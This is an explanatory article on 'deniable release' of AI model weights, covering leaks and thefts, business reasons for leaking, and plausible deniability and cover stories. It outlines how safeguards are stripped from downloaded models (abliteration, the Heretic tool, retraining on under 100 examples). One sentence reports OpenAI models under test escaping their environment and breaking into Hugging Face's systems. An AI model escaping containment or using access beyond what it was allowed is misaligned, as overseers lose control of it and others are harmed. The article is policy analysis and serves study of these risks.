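# Deniable release of AI models: leaks, lost control and who answers for them

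## What it means for an AI model to get out

Deniable release is the spread of an AI model by a route that its developer planned, tolerated or carelessly left open, when the developer can credibly deny releasing it. The idea draws on research into companies that secretly leak their own information and governments that deny their part in covert operations. Unlike most things that leak, an AI model is a computer file that does skilled work for whoever has it, and this creates many of the difficulties over responsibility, release policy and law.

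### Weights and what a copy allows

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Finding those numbers is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights, however, are easy to carry away. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable models, describes them as in effect one computer file and treats obtaining them as equivalent to training the model. The file doesn't contain the training data or the developers' know-how, though, so someone with a copy can use and alter the model but would struggle to build its successor.

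The holder is the organisation, usually the developer, that controls a model's weights before they get out. Many users have only hosted access, which means they send requests to the holder's servers and receive answers but never a copy of the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the holder can do when it hosts the model: watch how people use it, cap their usage, spot odd activity, cut off an account, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse, or shut the model down. The holder can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

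A company that hosts an AI model can switch it off for everyone only if nobody else holds a copy of the weights. The developer Anthropic did this in June 2026 with its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department barred it from giving foreigners access to them, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Access returned about three weeks later, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

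A person with a copy of the model can run it on their own machine or on rented ones. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the developer cannot see what people do with it or trace a harmful use to its source.

How hard a safeguard is to remove depends on where it sits. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs running alongside the model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable. Refusals are harder to remove because training has built them into the weights. One technique, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and suppresses it. This took a working knowledge of models' internals until late 2025, when a tool named Heretic reduced the job to a single typed command. *Uncensored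 Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted about 89 new models stripped of safeguards each month on Hugging Face, a large public library of models, before Heretic and about 338 a month after it.

Someone with a copy can also retrain it on new examples. People do this to adapt a general model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and the same method will teach a model things its developer deliberately left out. Researchers have tried to harden weights against such retraining, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that fewer than 100 examples can undo the hardening.

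Serving and retraining the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This is consistent with 10a Labs' collection, in which 41% of the entries were models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. But anyone with a copy, whatever the model's size, can give it to someone better equipped.

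### The ways a model becomes available

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with their weights, training data and code. With hosted access, people can use a model, such as the image generator Midjourney v7, while the developer keeps the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer officially publishes the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, by Casper and colleagues' count.

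Gated access lies between these. The holder gives access only to approved recipients, and what they receive varies. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Mythos to 40 large technology firms, to give them time to fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them. Those firms used the model on Anthropic's terms. In 2023 Meta had researchers apply for its language model LLaMA through a form, and it gave successful applicants the weights themselves.

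For deniable release, the critical boundary on this scale is the point where any outsider first has the weights, because the holder then depends on that person's honesty and computer security. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary one step later, where the weights become public.

The remaining routes are unofficial. A leak is a disclosure that the organisation's leadership did not authorise, typically by an employee or an approved recipient. LLaMA, for example, leaked about a week after Meta announced it. In a theft, an outsider takes the file. Hackers attacked the server of NovelAI, a subscription service for generating anime-style pictures, in October 2022 and released its model and training code, days after the picture service had opened.

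People can gain unauthorized access to a model without obtaining its weights. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, a small group from a private online forum reached Mythos through a system meant for Anthropic's outside vendors. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, added that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from material stolen earlier from another company. Neither account suggests that Anthropic wanted the group to get in. Because the model was still running on servers Anthropic controlled, the company could in principle shut the group out, whereas Meta could not cut off anyone who had downloaded LLaMA.

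### Why a leaked model differs from leaked information

Nobody can recall a leaked AI model, just as nobody can recall a leaked memorandum once people have read it. The first difference is that a memorandum can have consequences only through the people who read it, while a model does work, even for people who understand nothing about how it was made.

The NovelAI theft allowed an unusually clean measurement of how a leaked model can affect a market. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) examines a Chinese platform where customers commission pictures from freelance artists. According to the paper, China had no domestic image-generation service before the theft, and foreign ones were hard to reach. The stolen model then spread through Chinese social media with instructions for using it. Because it drew only anime, other genres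 could serve as a comparison. Using 197,068 order records, the paper subtracts the change in the wallpaper market from the change in the market for anime character paintings over the same period. By this measure, average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. The exact sizes depend on the assumption that the two markets would otherwise have kept moving together, as they had until then. The leak did not ruin existing artists as a group, since those already on the platform won 97% of the later orders. But the study shows that a stolen file could reshape a market within months, even one its owner had never served.

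Copying a model costs almost nothing, and an exact copy performs as well as the original. Volunteers often compress models to run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs identified 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, and found that other people had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times. Taking down one upload therefore leaves the model available elsewhere. These models began as official open-weight releases, but a leaked model could spread through the same channels.

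Deleting a published model does not remove the copies other people have made. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model, WizardLM 2, then deleted them within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on the forum 4chan, traced the models that its users shared through one outside platform. The original hosts no longer carried, or had at some point removed, 63% of these models, but all of those could still be downloaded through other links. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that takedowns still put a significant barrier in front of casual misusers, while determined ones find another copy.

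Once a model is out, repairing it is as difficult as recalling it. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user. Casper and colleagues note that it cannot do the same for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but each user decides whether to install it. Repair is even harder after a leak, because the developer does not know who the users are and they have reason not to come forward.

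The stakes of a leak fall over time as open-weight models catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that holds, leaking a leading model mostly gives the public capabilities it would have had some months later anyway. Those months can still matter a good deal. Anthropic held Mythos back to give defenders a little time.

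### Three grades of deniable release

Deniable release has three grades, depending on what the model's holder knew and did. It is planned when leadership arranges for the model to get out, for instance by giving the file to someone it expects to post it. It is tolerated when leadership foresees or notices the leak and leaves the route open. It is careless when nobody in charge wanted the model out but the holder neglected precautions that a competent organisation would have taken. The grade doesn't depend on whether the holder benefits, since a company can gain customers or goodwill from a leak it worked hard to prevent and lose heavily from one it arranged.

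WizardLM 2 falls outside all three. Missing the test was careless, but Microsoft's researchers had posted the model openly, so the release was not deniable.

A theft that the holder took reasonable care to prevent also falls outside. How much care is reasonable depends on the attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A theft by a foreign intelligence service is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, whereas a loss through a password shared widely in the office would be strong evidence. According to the same report, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights was known as of December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the NovelAI theft unless the report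 meant only leading models, since NovelAI's was an adaptation of an existing image generator, Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues needed only to establish that the attack on NovelAI came without warning, which leaves open how well the company had guarded its server.

Grading a case does not settle who must answer for it. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct and to face consequences for it. Blame is a judgement that somebody acted wrongly, which anyone may make, with or without the power to enforce it. Legal liability is the form of accountability that courts and statutes impose, usually as compensation or a penalty, and sometimes on people who did nothing blameworthy. A single incident can give rise to one of these without the others. In 2026 OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement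 Delangue, said the company believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, yet The Record, a security news site, still expected the incident to raise questions of liability. Once a model has got out, several strangers, often in different countries, may alter it and pass it along before anyone comes to harm. Casper and colleagues observe that such long chains make it harder to establish who is accountable.

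### A hypothetical: 2,000 approved researchers

Suppose a company lets 2,000 approved researchers download a model's weights. Within a week, the weights appear on a public file-sharing network. The company says truthfully that it did not post them there.

A leak can be likely even when almost every researcher is trustworthy. If each of the 2,000 researchers independently has a probability *p* of passing the file on, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^2000. When *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is about 86%, compared with about 4% if only 40 people with the same *p* had received the file. When *p* is one in ten thousand, the chance with 2,000 researchers is still about 18%. Real people do not decide independently, and nobody knows the true value of *p*, but there is reason to think it is not tiny. *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, a commentary on Meta's leak,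 says that many people in technology see the hoarding of models as an injustice, and that when thousands of people have access, at least one of them will very likely want to leak.

So a leak was likely, and the company could have worked that out beforehand, but this does not show that the company wanted one. The same public facts fit several explanations. If an executive chose the researchers in the hope that one of them would post the file, the release was planned. If the security staff warned that a leak was close to certain and leadership went ahead without changing anything, the release was tolerated. If nobody estimated the risk and the company approved every applicant with a working email address, the company was careless. If the company vetted each researcher, insisted on secure storage, and lost the file when a criminal group broke into a well-defended university server, the file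 was stolen. Most people would excuse the company for the theft, though they might still ask why the research needed 2,000 copies.

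## Why companies leak on purpose or profit from copying

Some companies have leaked their own secrets on purpose, though most guard them and punish employees who give them away. Others have earned more money because people copied their products. Management scholars and economists studied both long before large AI models existed, and some of their explanations apply to these models better than others.

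### Covert leaks

In 2015 the management scholars David Hannah, Ian McCarthy and Jan Kietzmann classified companies' deliberate leaks by whether the content is true or invented and whether the company leaks openly or covertly. A leak is open if the company admits that it let the secret out, and covert if the company pretends that the disclosure was a mistake or that it doesn't know about it.

Combining the two distinctions gives four types. In informing, a company openly discloses something true. The drug company Merck did this when it put human gene sequences into a public database. *Cui Bono?* (Alexy, George and Salter, 2013) explains the move as an attempt to stop specialist firms from monopolising the sequences. In dissembling, a company openly presents something invented, as Enron did in 1998 when its employees staged a busy trading floor for visiting analysts. In misdirecting, a company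 covertly leaks something invented, for example by leaving a false product plan where a rival's staff will find it. In provoking, a company covertly leaks something true.

A planned deniable release of a model would be a case of provoking, since the file is genuine and the holder denies having put it out. In a 2010 interview with WNYC Studios, John Martellaro, a former senior marketing manager at Apple, described how he had run deniable leaks, which he called controlled leaks, on instructions from above. He would have a casual, friendly conversation with a reporter. Nobody sent an email, so there was no paper trail, and a reporter who wanted the relationship to last kept Martellaro's name out of the story. Apple might want to pre-empt a competitor, test reactions to a price, or make sure people came to a launch expecting the right product. *Apple and the Controlled Leak* (Sparks, 2010) quotes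 an article in which Martellaro wrote that Apple could always blame "an editorial misunderstanding" if it had to. Leaks like these are plants, meaning disclosures that leadership authorises but does not put its name to.

Martellaro's account is good evidence that Apple planted some stories, but much weaker evidence that it planted any particular one. A Wall Street Journal report that Apple would soon unveil a tablet computer prompted the interview. Martellaro called his view that Apple had planted the report "a shrewd guess", and the Journal declined to discuss its newsgathering. Gruber (2010), who writes a blog about Apple, had never received a controlled leak and knew nobody who had. He thought Apple might give them only to the Journal. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) looked at the stories that came out before a later Apple launch and found it hard to tell planted stories from unauthorised leaks.

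The same difficulty applies to the iPhone prototype that an Apple engineer left in a California bar in 2010. The website Gizmodo bought the phone and published pictures of it, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. Hannah and his co-authors do not claim that Apple lost the phone on purpose. Apple demanded it back, and police searched the home of a Gizmodo editor, which suggests that the loss was not staged.

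If the public finds out about a covert leak, the company has to answer for its denial as well as for the disclosure. In the Journal's tablet story, an Apple spokesman said the company did not comment on rumours. Martellaro's interviewer, Bob Garfield, pointed out that if Apple had planted the story, this was disingenuous at best and fundamentally dishonest at worst. Martellaro cheerfully agreed. A company known for misleading the public this way will find it harder to get people to believe its true denials, and its employees may wonder why management can leak when they would be fired for it. Leaking a model could do the company much more damage, because anyone harmed by the model could argue that the company had released it deliberately.

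Hannah and his co-authors suggest that careful leakers do well, since some of the most prolific are among the most profitable companies in the world. But this doesn't show that leaking made them profitable. The paper relies on reported examples, and journalists write far more about Apple than about an obscure manufacturer, so it is more likely to include leaks from successful companies. It also misses covert leaks that nobody detected. Its classification is a good guide to the kinds of leak that are possible, but it doesn't show how common each kind is or how often it benefits the company.

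Apple also gave away much less than an AI developer would. It leaked only the news of a tablet, whereas a company that leaks a model's weights gives away the product itself, so it would need a better reason than publicity.

### Giving knowledge away openly

One reason companies might leak on purpose is to get help from outsiders. The management scholar Tim Hannigan suggested in the Alberta School of Business' *The value of rumours in tech innovation* (2019) that technology companies might leak to rumour sites to draw out feedback and ideas. The more developed theory concerns selective revealing, in which a company chooses to disclose irrevocably some of the knowledge it could have kept to itself, and lets even its competitors use it.

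In *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006), Joachim Henkel used a sample of 268 to study embedded Linux, versions of the free Linux operating system built into devices. Companies voluntarily contributed many of their own developments to the public code, and other companies gave them informal help in return. Henkel concluded that the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks, as long as companies choose deliberately what to reveal.

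IBM's release of Eclipse, a tool for writing software, shows how a company can benefit when others copy its work. According to Alexy and colleagues, IBM published the core of the program, including its source code. Many companies then stopped building similar tools and adapted Eclipse instead, and many of them published their adaptations. Eclipse became the standard tool even on platforms controlled by IBM's fiercest rivals, Microsoft and Sun, where IBM had had little presence. IBM could now sell its other products to a much larger group of users.

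Alexy and colleagues argue that a company can gain even from people who take its knowledge and give nothing back. Those people learn to work with the company's designs and technical language, so the company can more easily use what they produce later. They may also support the company's design if it competes to become the industry standard.

Much of this carries over to AI models. If outsiders compress or retrain a model and publish their work, the holder can copy it. Once they have written tools for the model's file format and internal structure, they also have a reason to choose the holder's next model. A free model can also put pressure on rivals that charge for theirs. Alexy and colleagues expect companies to reveal more when a competing technology threatens to replace their own. Their example is Netscape, which published essential parts of its products when Microsoft was overwhelming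 it in the browser market. By this reasoning, a developer that has fallen behind has more to gain from free copies of its model than the market leader does.

However, a company that denies releasing its model gives up part of the benefit. When a company reveals knowledge openly, others can see that it wants to collaborate, and they can trust it because it cannot take the knowledge back. They can't infer this from a leak. A business that builds on a leaked model also risks a lawsuit, so the people who do so will tend to be hobbyists and students. The company still gains when people get used to its designs, because that doesn't depend on how they got the file.

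*Cui Bono?* is a work of theory, and its examples are mostly successes, but it does name some risks: a company may reveal more than it meant to, lose control of its product's development, or find that nobody is interested. In *Performance Consequences of Selective Revealing*, Alexy, Hausberg and Spaeth used computer simulations to study when revealing knowledge benefits a company. The better imitators were at copying the revealed knowledge and predicting its effects, the more likely they were to outperform the company that had revealed it. Contributions from volunteers were key to any benefit. Copying a model's weights takes no skill, so a developer hoping to gain from a leak would need many volunteers.

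### When copying raises profit

Selective revealing is public and deliberate, so it resembles an official open-weight release. Research on software piracy covers companies that forbid copying but may gain from it anyway. That situation is closer to a tolerated leak.

In a 2013 article for IPdigIT, the economist Paul Belleflamme describes several ways copying can raise a producer's profit. Someone who tries an illegal copy may later buy a legal one. Copying can also increase demand for other things the producer sells. And some products have what economists call a network effect: they become more attractive as more people use them, whether or not those people paid.

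Conner and Rumelt analysed the network effect in *Software Piracy* (1991). When many people use a program, a new customer spends less on learning and customising it. Copying adds users, so paying customers may accept a higher price. Katz (2005) reports in *A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy* that leaving a program unprotected can be the best policy if the network effect is strong and protection would make most copiers stop using the program rather than buy it.

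Suppose 100 businesses would buy a program and 300 students would use it only if they could copy it. Each business is willing to pay $50 plus 10 cents for every person or business using the program. If the company prevents copying, there are 100 users, the price is $60 and revenue is $6,000. If it allows copying, there are 400 users and the price can rise to $90. If 20 of the businesses then copy the program too, and the other 80 still pay because they want technical support or fear a lawsuit, revenue is $7,200.

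The company gains from copying only if both parts of the condition hold. If each user added 2 cents to the price instead of 10, revenue would be $5,200 with protection and $4,640 without it. At 10 cents, protection would bring in more revenue if it turned just 17 of the 300 students into buyers willing to pay as much as the businesses.

Shy and Thisse (1999) added a competitor in *A Strategic Approach to Software Protection*, where two companies each decide whether to protect their software. Both do when network effects are very weak, but neither does when they are strong, because each wants the larger user base. When network effects are between these levels, only one company protects its software, and the one that allows copying earns more.

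In *Impact of Network Externality on End-User Piracy*, Poddar and Lu (2017) used different assumptions and reached nearly the opposite result. In their model, the company can spend money to deter copying, and the copy is worse than the original. Each additional copier raises the value of the original and the free copy by the same amount, so the original gains no advantage. Allowing copying is then profitable only if customers value the product very differently from one another and copyright protection is weak. Stronger network effects make it less likely to be profitable. Poddar and Lu also report an objection from King and Lampe (2003), who showed that allowing copying may not be profitable for a company that can charge likely copiers a different price. In the example above, a cheap student edition would attract many of the same students and bring in some money too.

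The best-known measurement, a study by Givon and colleagues that Katz describes, supports the view that copying can help sales. It covered spreadsheets and word processors in Britain from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. Six out of seven users had pirated copies, but those users helped generate more than 80% of sales by influencing other people. The researchers inferred this from a model of how software spreads and did not ask buyers what had persuaded them.

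How much a leak hurts an AI developer depends heavily on what it sells. A company that charges for hosted access to a model could lose customers to a free copy that performs just as well, while one that earns its money elsewhere has fewer sales to lose. Meta, for example, earns most of its revenue from advertising and was not selling LLaMA when the model leaked in March 2023.

### Who gained from the LLaMA leak

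Two months later, a Google employee wrote in a memo that Meta was the main beneficiary. An anonymous person shared the memo on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily overcome. Fortune (2023) identified the employee as Luke Sernau, an engineer.

Sernau thought that volunteers were improving LLaMA faster than Google could improve its own models. Within about two weeks of the leak, a programmer had it running at a practical speed on the ordinary processor of a MacBook. A day later, researchers from several universities released a version they had retrained for $300. They rated it about equal to Google's chatbot, Bard, although Sernau considered their test suspect. Because most of this work used LLaMA's design, Meta could put it straight into its own products. Sernau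 called Meta "the one clear winner" and said it had gained a planet's worth of free labour. He asked who would pay for a restricted Google product when a good unrestricted one was free.

There is little doubt that the leak spurred the volunteers' work, and Fortune likewise credited it with jump-starting progress among open-source developers. It is less certain that Meta gained. The memo was one employee's opinion, and Sernau was arguing that Google should publish some weights of its own. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said he believed the memo was real but rejected its conclusions. Sernau explained how Meta could use the volunteers' work, but he did not show that Meta had used it or earned anything from it. Any advantage Meta had may not have lasted, because Sernau's timeline shows that the company Cerebras released models trained from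 scratch less than four weeks after the leak. He noted that the volunteers no longer depended on LLaMA.

In July 2023 Meta officially released a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Developers could then build on weights that Meta had given them, so any later benefit to Meta may have come from this release rather than the leak. The release suggests that by July Meta saw open weights as good for its business, but it is weak evidence of what Meta wanted in February, when it gave the original weights only to approved researchers.

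### Why a gain does not show a plan

Even if Meta gained a great deal from the leak, that would not show that it had planned it, because companies often benefit from disclosures they did not choose. Alexy and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Yang and others, who found that a company whose knowledge escapes by accident may become more likely to receive valuable knowledge later. Yang and colleagues warned against reading this as advice to encourage such escapes. *The emergence of openness* (2014), by Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy, describes component makers that began to open up because their customers demanded it. Some realised only afterwards that this could be good for business.

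Microsoft's experience in China shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company intended to gain from copying or merely welcomed the gain. According to Datamation, the company at first charged the same prices there as elsewhere, and people copied its software instead of buying it. Microsoft responded with raids and lawsuits, which failed and gave it a reputation as a bully. In 1998 its co-founder Bill Gates told a university audience that as long as people in China were going to steal software, "we want them to steal ours". He expected to find a way to collect the money within the next decade, according to ITPro's *A question of piracy*. In 2007, according to Fortune (2018), he told the magazine that piracy made it easier for Microsoft to compete with Linux, which was free. But that same year Thomas Rubin (2007) of Microsoft told the International Copyright Forum in Beijing that effective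 copyright protection for software was critical.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in a press report reposted on Neowin, asked whether widespread piracy was lost revenue, a business model by accident or a business model by design. "Maybe all three," he said. Gates saw the advantage of piracy, but he was talking about which software people would steal if they were going to steal some, and Microsoft had tried to stop the copying. Katz argues more generally that software companies could have built in more protection against copying, and that leaving it out must have been partly a business decision. If he is right, some of them tolerated piracy. A critic making the same charge against the holder of a leaked model would need to show that the holder could have prevented the leak and chose not to.

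A company's gain from a leak is weak evidence that it planned the leak, because companies often gain from unplanned leaks too. Suppose that, before considering who benefited, an investigator sees a 5% chance that a company planned the leak of its model. Suppose also that companies gain from 90% of planned leaks and 60% of unplanned ones. Learning that the company gained should then raise the investigator's estimate only to about 7%. These figures are invented, but the estimate will barely move whenever companies gain from unplanned leaks almost as often as from planned ones. An email from before the leak, in which an executive asked somebody to post the file, would raise the estimate far more, because such an email would be very unlikely to exist if the company had planned nothing.

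## How plausible deniability works and when it fails

Plausible deniability is the ability to deny responsibility because the available evidence leaves another explanation credible. For example, a company that plans a leak can avoid writing any email that would prove it. Most research on plausible deniability concerns covert action, in which a government tries to influence events in another country while hiding its role. In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as ones planned so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them" if they came to light, according to *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018).

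### Protecting the organisation or its leader

The political scientist Michael Poznansky distinguishes two kinds of plausible deniability. In the state model, a government denies that it sponsored an operation. In the executive model, the head of government denies any personal part in what subordinates did. A government can fall back on the executive model when the state model fails. Cormac and Aldrich quote Gregory Treverton, who wrote that early American covert action was meant to protect the government if possible, and at least the president if not.

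After an AI model leaks, the company might deny having released the weights, or its chief executive might deny knowing that staff released them. If a server log shows that the first upload came from inside the company, the company can no longer blame an outsider, but the chief executive can still claim ignorance. A memo in which the chief executive approved the upload defeats both denials. A chief executive who blames a rogue employee concedes that the file came from the company.

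Leaders can deliberately avoid knowing what their staff do. They can ask for a result without asking how staff will get it, or keep risky plans out of their own briefings. After inquiries into the CIA, the US Congress made this harder for presidents by requiring them to report covert actions in a document called a presidential finding. A company could require a named executive to approve in writing every decision to give outsiders a copy of a model's weights. The executive could then no longer deny knowing who had the weights, though they could still deny wanting a leak.

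### Denials that few people believe

A denial can be useful even when hardly anybody believes it. Cormac and Aldrich argue that scholars have confused whether people can see who was behind an operation with whether the government admits it. Many operations that historians count as successes were visible to their targets, but the government never acknowledged them. Cormac and Aldrich call this implausible deniability.

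In 1964, British officials distinguished between untraceable and deniable operations. An operation was untraceable if nobody could prove Britain's part in it and, ideally, nobody even suspected it. It was deniable if Britain was probably involved and there was some evidence of this, but ministers could still get away with denying it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain's secret war in Yemen in the 1960s was only deniable. President Nasser of Egypt, whose interests it targeted, knew who was running it and even sent them a Christmas card.

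One reason to keep up such a denial is that an admission would force others to respond. In February 2018, dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. Cormac and Aldrich think Russia helped defuse the crisis by not acknowledging them. Another reason is that a denial can delay the target's investigation or retaliation until the damage is done. When Russia intervened in Ukraine in 2014, Western news outlets reported its flat denials respectfully despite ample evidence of its involvement.

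Governments can also reveal a secret without officially acknowledging it. Unnamed American officials gave reporters details of the CIA's drone campaign in Yemen, probably with the White House's approval. The resulting stories built public support and mentioned that Yemen had consented, while the United States technically kept its promise not to reveal Yemen's involvement. Cormac and Aldrich take this example from the law professor David Pozen.

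The argument about avoiding war hardly applies to an AI developer, but the argument about delay applies well. People can copy a leaked model around the world in days, while an investigation into who released it may take months. A company also has good reason to maintain a denial that the public finds laughable, because a regulator or plaintiff could use an admission against the company. How much the denial helps depends on what the regulator or plaintiff must prove.

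Implausible denials also harm the organisation that makes them. Once people assume it is secretly behind events, they start blaming it for things it did not do. During the insurgency in Iraq, a rumour spread that the CIA was flying in Saudi suicide bombers to punish the Iraqis. A company with a reputation for arranging leaks could expect similar suspicion if someone really did steal one of its models.

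Cormac and Aldrich show that deniability was often much weaker than official doctrine implied. They can't show how often it works, because a perfectly deniable operation would not appear in their evidence, and they acknowledge that some operations have probably never come to light. Any study of AI leaks has the same gap, because a company that arranged a leak and hid its role would look like a victim.

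### Cover stories

An organisation can hide every document and witness and still come under suspicion. Poznansky lists three threats to a government's deniability: leaks, rival intelligence services, and information and communication technology. All three can produce direct evidence. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) adds circumstantial evidence. People know what a government wanted and what it could do in secret, and they have some idea how likely the result was without its help. If an unlikely result suits the government perfectly, they may blame the government without any direct evidence.

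A government can reduce this suspicion by giving people another explanation for the result. Joseph and Malis define a cover story as a public action that makes an audience less likely to believe that a secret one caused a success. Suppose a government openly imposes sanctions on a foreign ruler while secretly arming rebels. If the ruler falls, the government can credit the sanctions.

Joseph and Malis first work out what the audience should believe, taking the government's habits as given. The government may act publicly, covertly, both ways or not at all. The audience sees any public action and whether the policy succeeded, and has some chance of seeing direct evidence of covert action. Suppose, using some of the values from their charts, that all four choices are equally likely and that direct evidence of a covert action emerges half the time. The government gets the result it wants 25%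 of the time if it does nothing, 50% if it acts only publicly or only covertly, and 75% if it does both.

After a success with no direct evidence, the chance that the government acted covertly is 50% if it did nothing in public and 43% if it took public action, because the public action could explain some successes. These figures assume the result had a 25% chance of happening without any government action. If the result had only a 10% chance of happening anyway, the chance of covert action rises to 71% without a public action but stays at 43% with one. If the result had a 40% chance of happening anyway, luck is already a credible explanation and the government does not need a cover story. The chance of covert action is then only 38% without a public action, so acting publicly makes the government look slightly worse.

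A cover story also fails if governments that act covertly nearly always act publicly too, because the audience would then treat the public action as a sign of covert action. Joseph and Malis find more generally that public action lowers suspicion as long as the two kinds of action do not occur together too often or strengthen each other's effects too much.

They then let the government choose its actions with the audience's reasoning in mind. The resulting game has two players, a leader and an audience. A scrupulous leader never thinks the benefits of covert action outweigh the moral wrong, while an unscrupulous one will use it whenever it is advantageous. The audience doesn't know which type the leader is, but at first thinks the leader is probably scrupulous.

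The game runs as follows:

1. The leader learns privately how well a public action would work and how costly a covert one would be.
2. The leader takes either action, both or neither.
3. The policy succeeds or fails, and if the leader acted covertly, direct evidence may emerge.
4. The audience sees the public action, the result and any direct evidence, and then rewards or punishes the leader.

The leader gains from success and from being rewarded, and loses something whenever action is taken. The audience wants to reward a scrupulous leader and punish an unscrupulous one, so it punishes when it thinks the leader is more likely unscrupulous than not.

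The outcome depends on transparency, which in this model means the chance that a covert action leaves direct evidence the audience sees. When transparency is high, even an unscrupulous leader does not risk covert action, so the audience attributes an unexplained success to luck. When transparency is moderate, an unscrupulous leader sometimes takes the risk but doesn't create a cover story. When transparency is low, a lack of evidence doesn't reassure the audience, which may punish an unexplained success as harshly as a proven covert action. An unscrupulous leader therefore sometimes adds a public action that is not worthwhile as policy, purely as a cover story.

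The cover story depends on the audience not knowing how effective the public action is. If everyone knew that the sanctions were useless, imposing them would expose the leader's covert action. Leaders have more reason to use a cover story when the public action has few downsides and the covert one is likely to succeed. The public action also draws attention to the issue and raises suspicion until the result is known. It helps the leader only afterwards, when people ask how the leader got what they wanted.

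The main historical case in *Cover Stories* is the 1954 overthrow of Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz. The CIA trained and armed 480 Guatemalans to remove him, while the Eisenhower administration publicly denounced his government, imposed a naval blockade to stop arms shipments and took the matter to the Organization of American States. Frank Wisner, a senior CIA official, had warned colleagues that "a strong circumstantial case could be as effective as actual evidentiary material". After Arbenz fell, the American ambassador answered questions in Congress about covert involvement by pointing to the naval patrol and the diplomacy. Two years later the historian Philip Taylor concluded that American diplomacy had helped bring Arbenz down, but found little evidence that American officials had joined the plot.

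The documents clearly show that officials feared circumstantial evidence. They are less clear about whether officials chose the public measures as a cover story. Joseph and Malis rely heavily on a memo in which Wisner described a proposal to delay the coup so that the government could do more in public first. They concede that the memo does not explain how this would have reduced suspicion, and Wisner argued against waiting. Eisenhower may instead have been using every means he had to put pressure on Arbenz. Joseph and Malis reply that some officials expected the public attacks to backfire by rallying Guatemalans behind Arbenz, which makes the attacks harder to explain as ordinary pressure.

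An example from the oil industry shows how a cover story can fail. In 2006 Australia and East Timor signed a treaty on sharing undersea oil and gas, and Australia got almost exactly the least generous terms that East Timor was willing to accept. Australia attributed this to hard bargaining, and it had indeed hired expensive lawyers and used delaying tactics. But its intelligence service had also bugged the offices of East Timor's negotiators. A whistleblower revealed this after learning that Australia's former foreign minister had taken on consultancy work for Woodside Petroleum, the company that profited most. The hard-bargaining explanation had satisfied outsiders, but it couldn't protect Australia from an insider who knew about the bugging. The former minister's consultancy work proved nothing by itself, but it helped prompt that insider to come forward with proof.

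### What loose control does to suspicion

The company in the earlier hypothetical gave a model's weights to 2,000 approved researchers, and within a week the weights were on a public network. Its research programme could serve as a cover story, because any of those researchers might have posted them. How well the cover story works depends on how carefully the company controlled the copies.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of companies in this position want the model to get out, and that it leaks from 90% of those companies. If a company does not want a leak, the chance of one is 5% under tight control, with few recipients and secure storage, and 60% under loose control, with thousands of copies and little vetting.

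Bayes' rule gives the probability that a company wanted the leak once the leak has happened:

P(wanted | leak) = P(wanted) × P(leak | wanted) ÷ P(leak)

If 1,000 such companies all have tight control, 90 of the 100 that want a leak get one, and so do 45 of the 900 that don't. That makes 135 leaks, of which 90, or 67%, were wanted. If all 1,000 have loose control instead, the 100 that want a leak still produce 90, but the other 900 produce 540. Only 90 of those 630 leaks, or 14%, were wanted.

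| | Tight control | Loose control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leaks the company wanted | 90 | 90 |
| Leaks the company did not want | 45 | 540 |
| Chance that a given leak was wanted | 67% | 14% |

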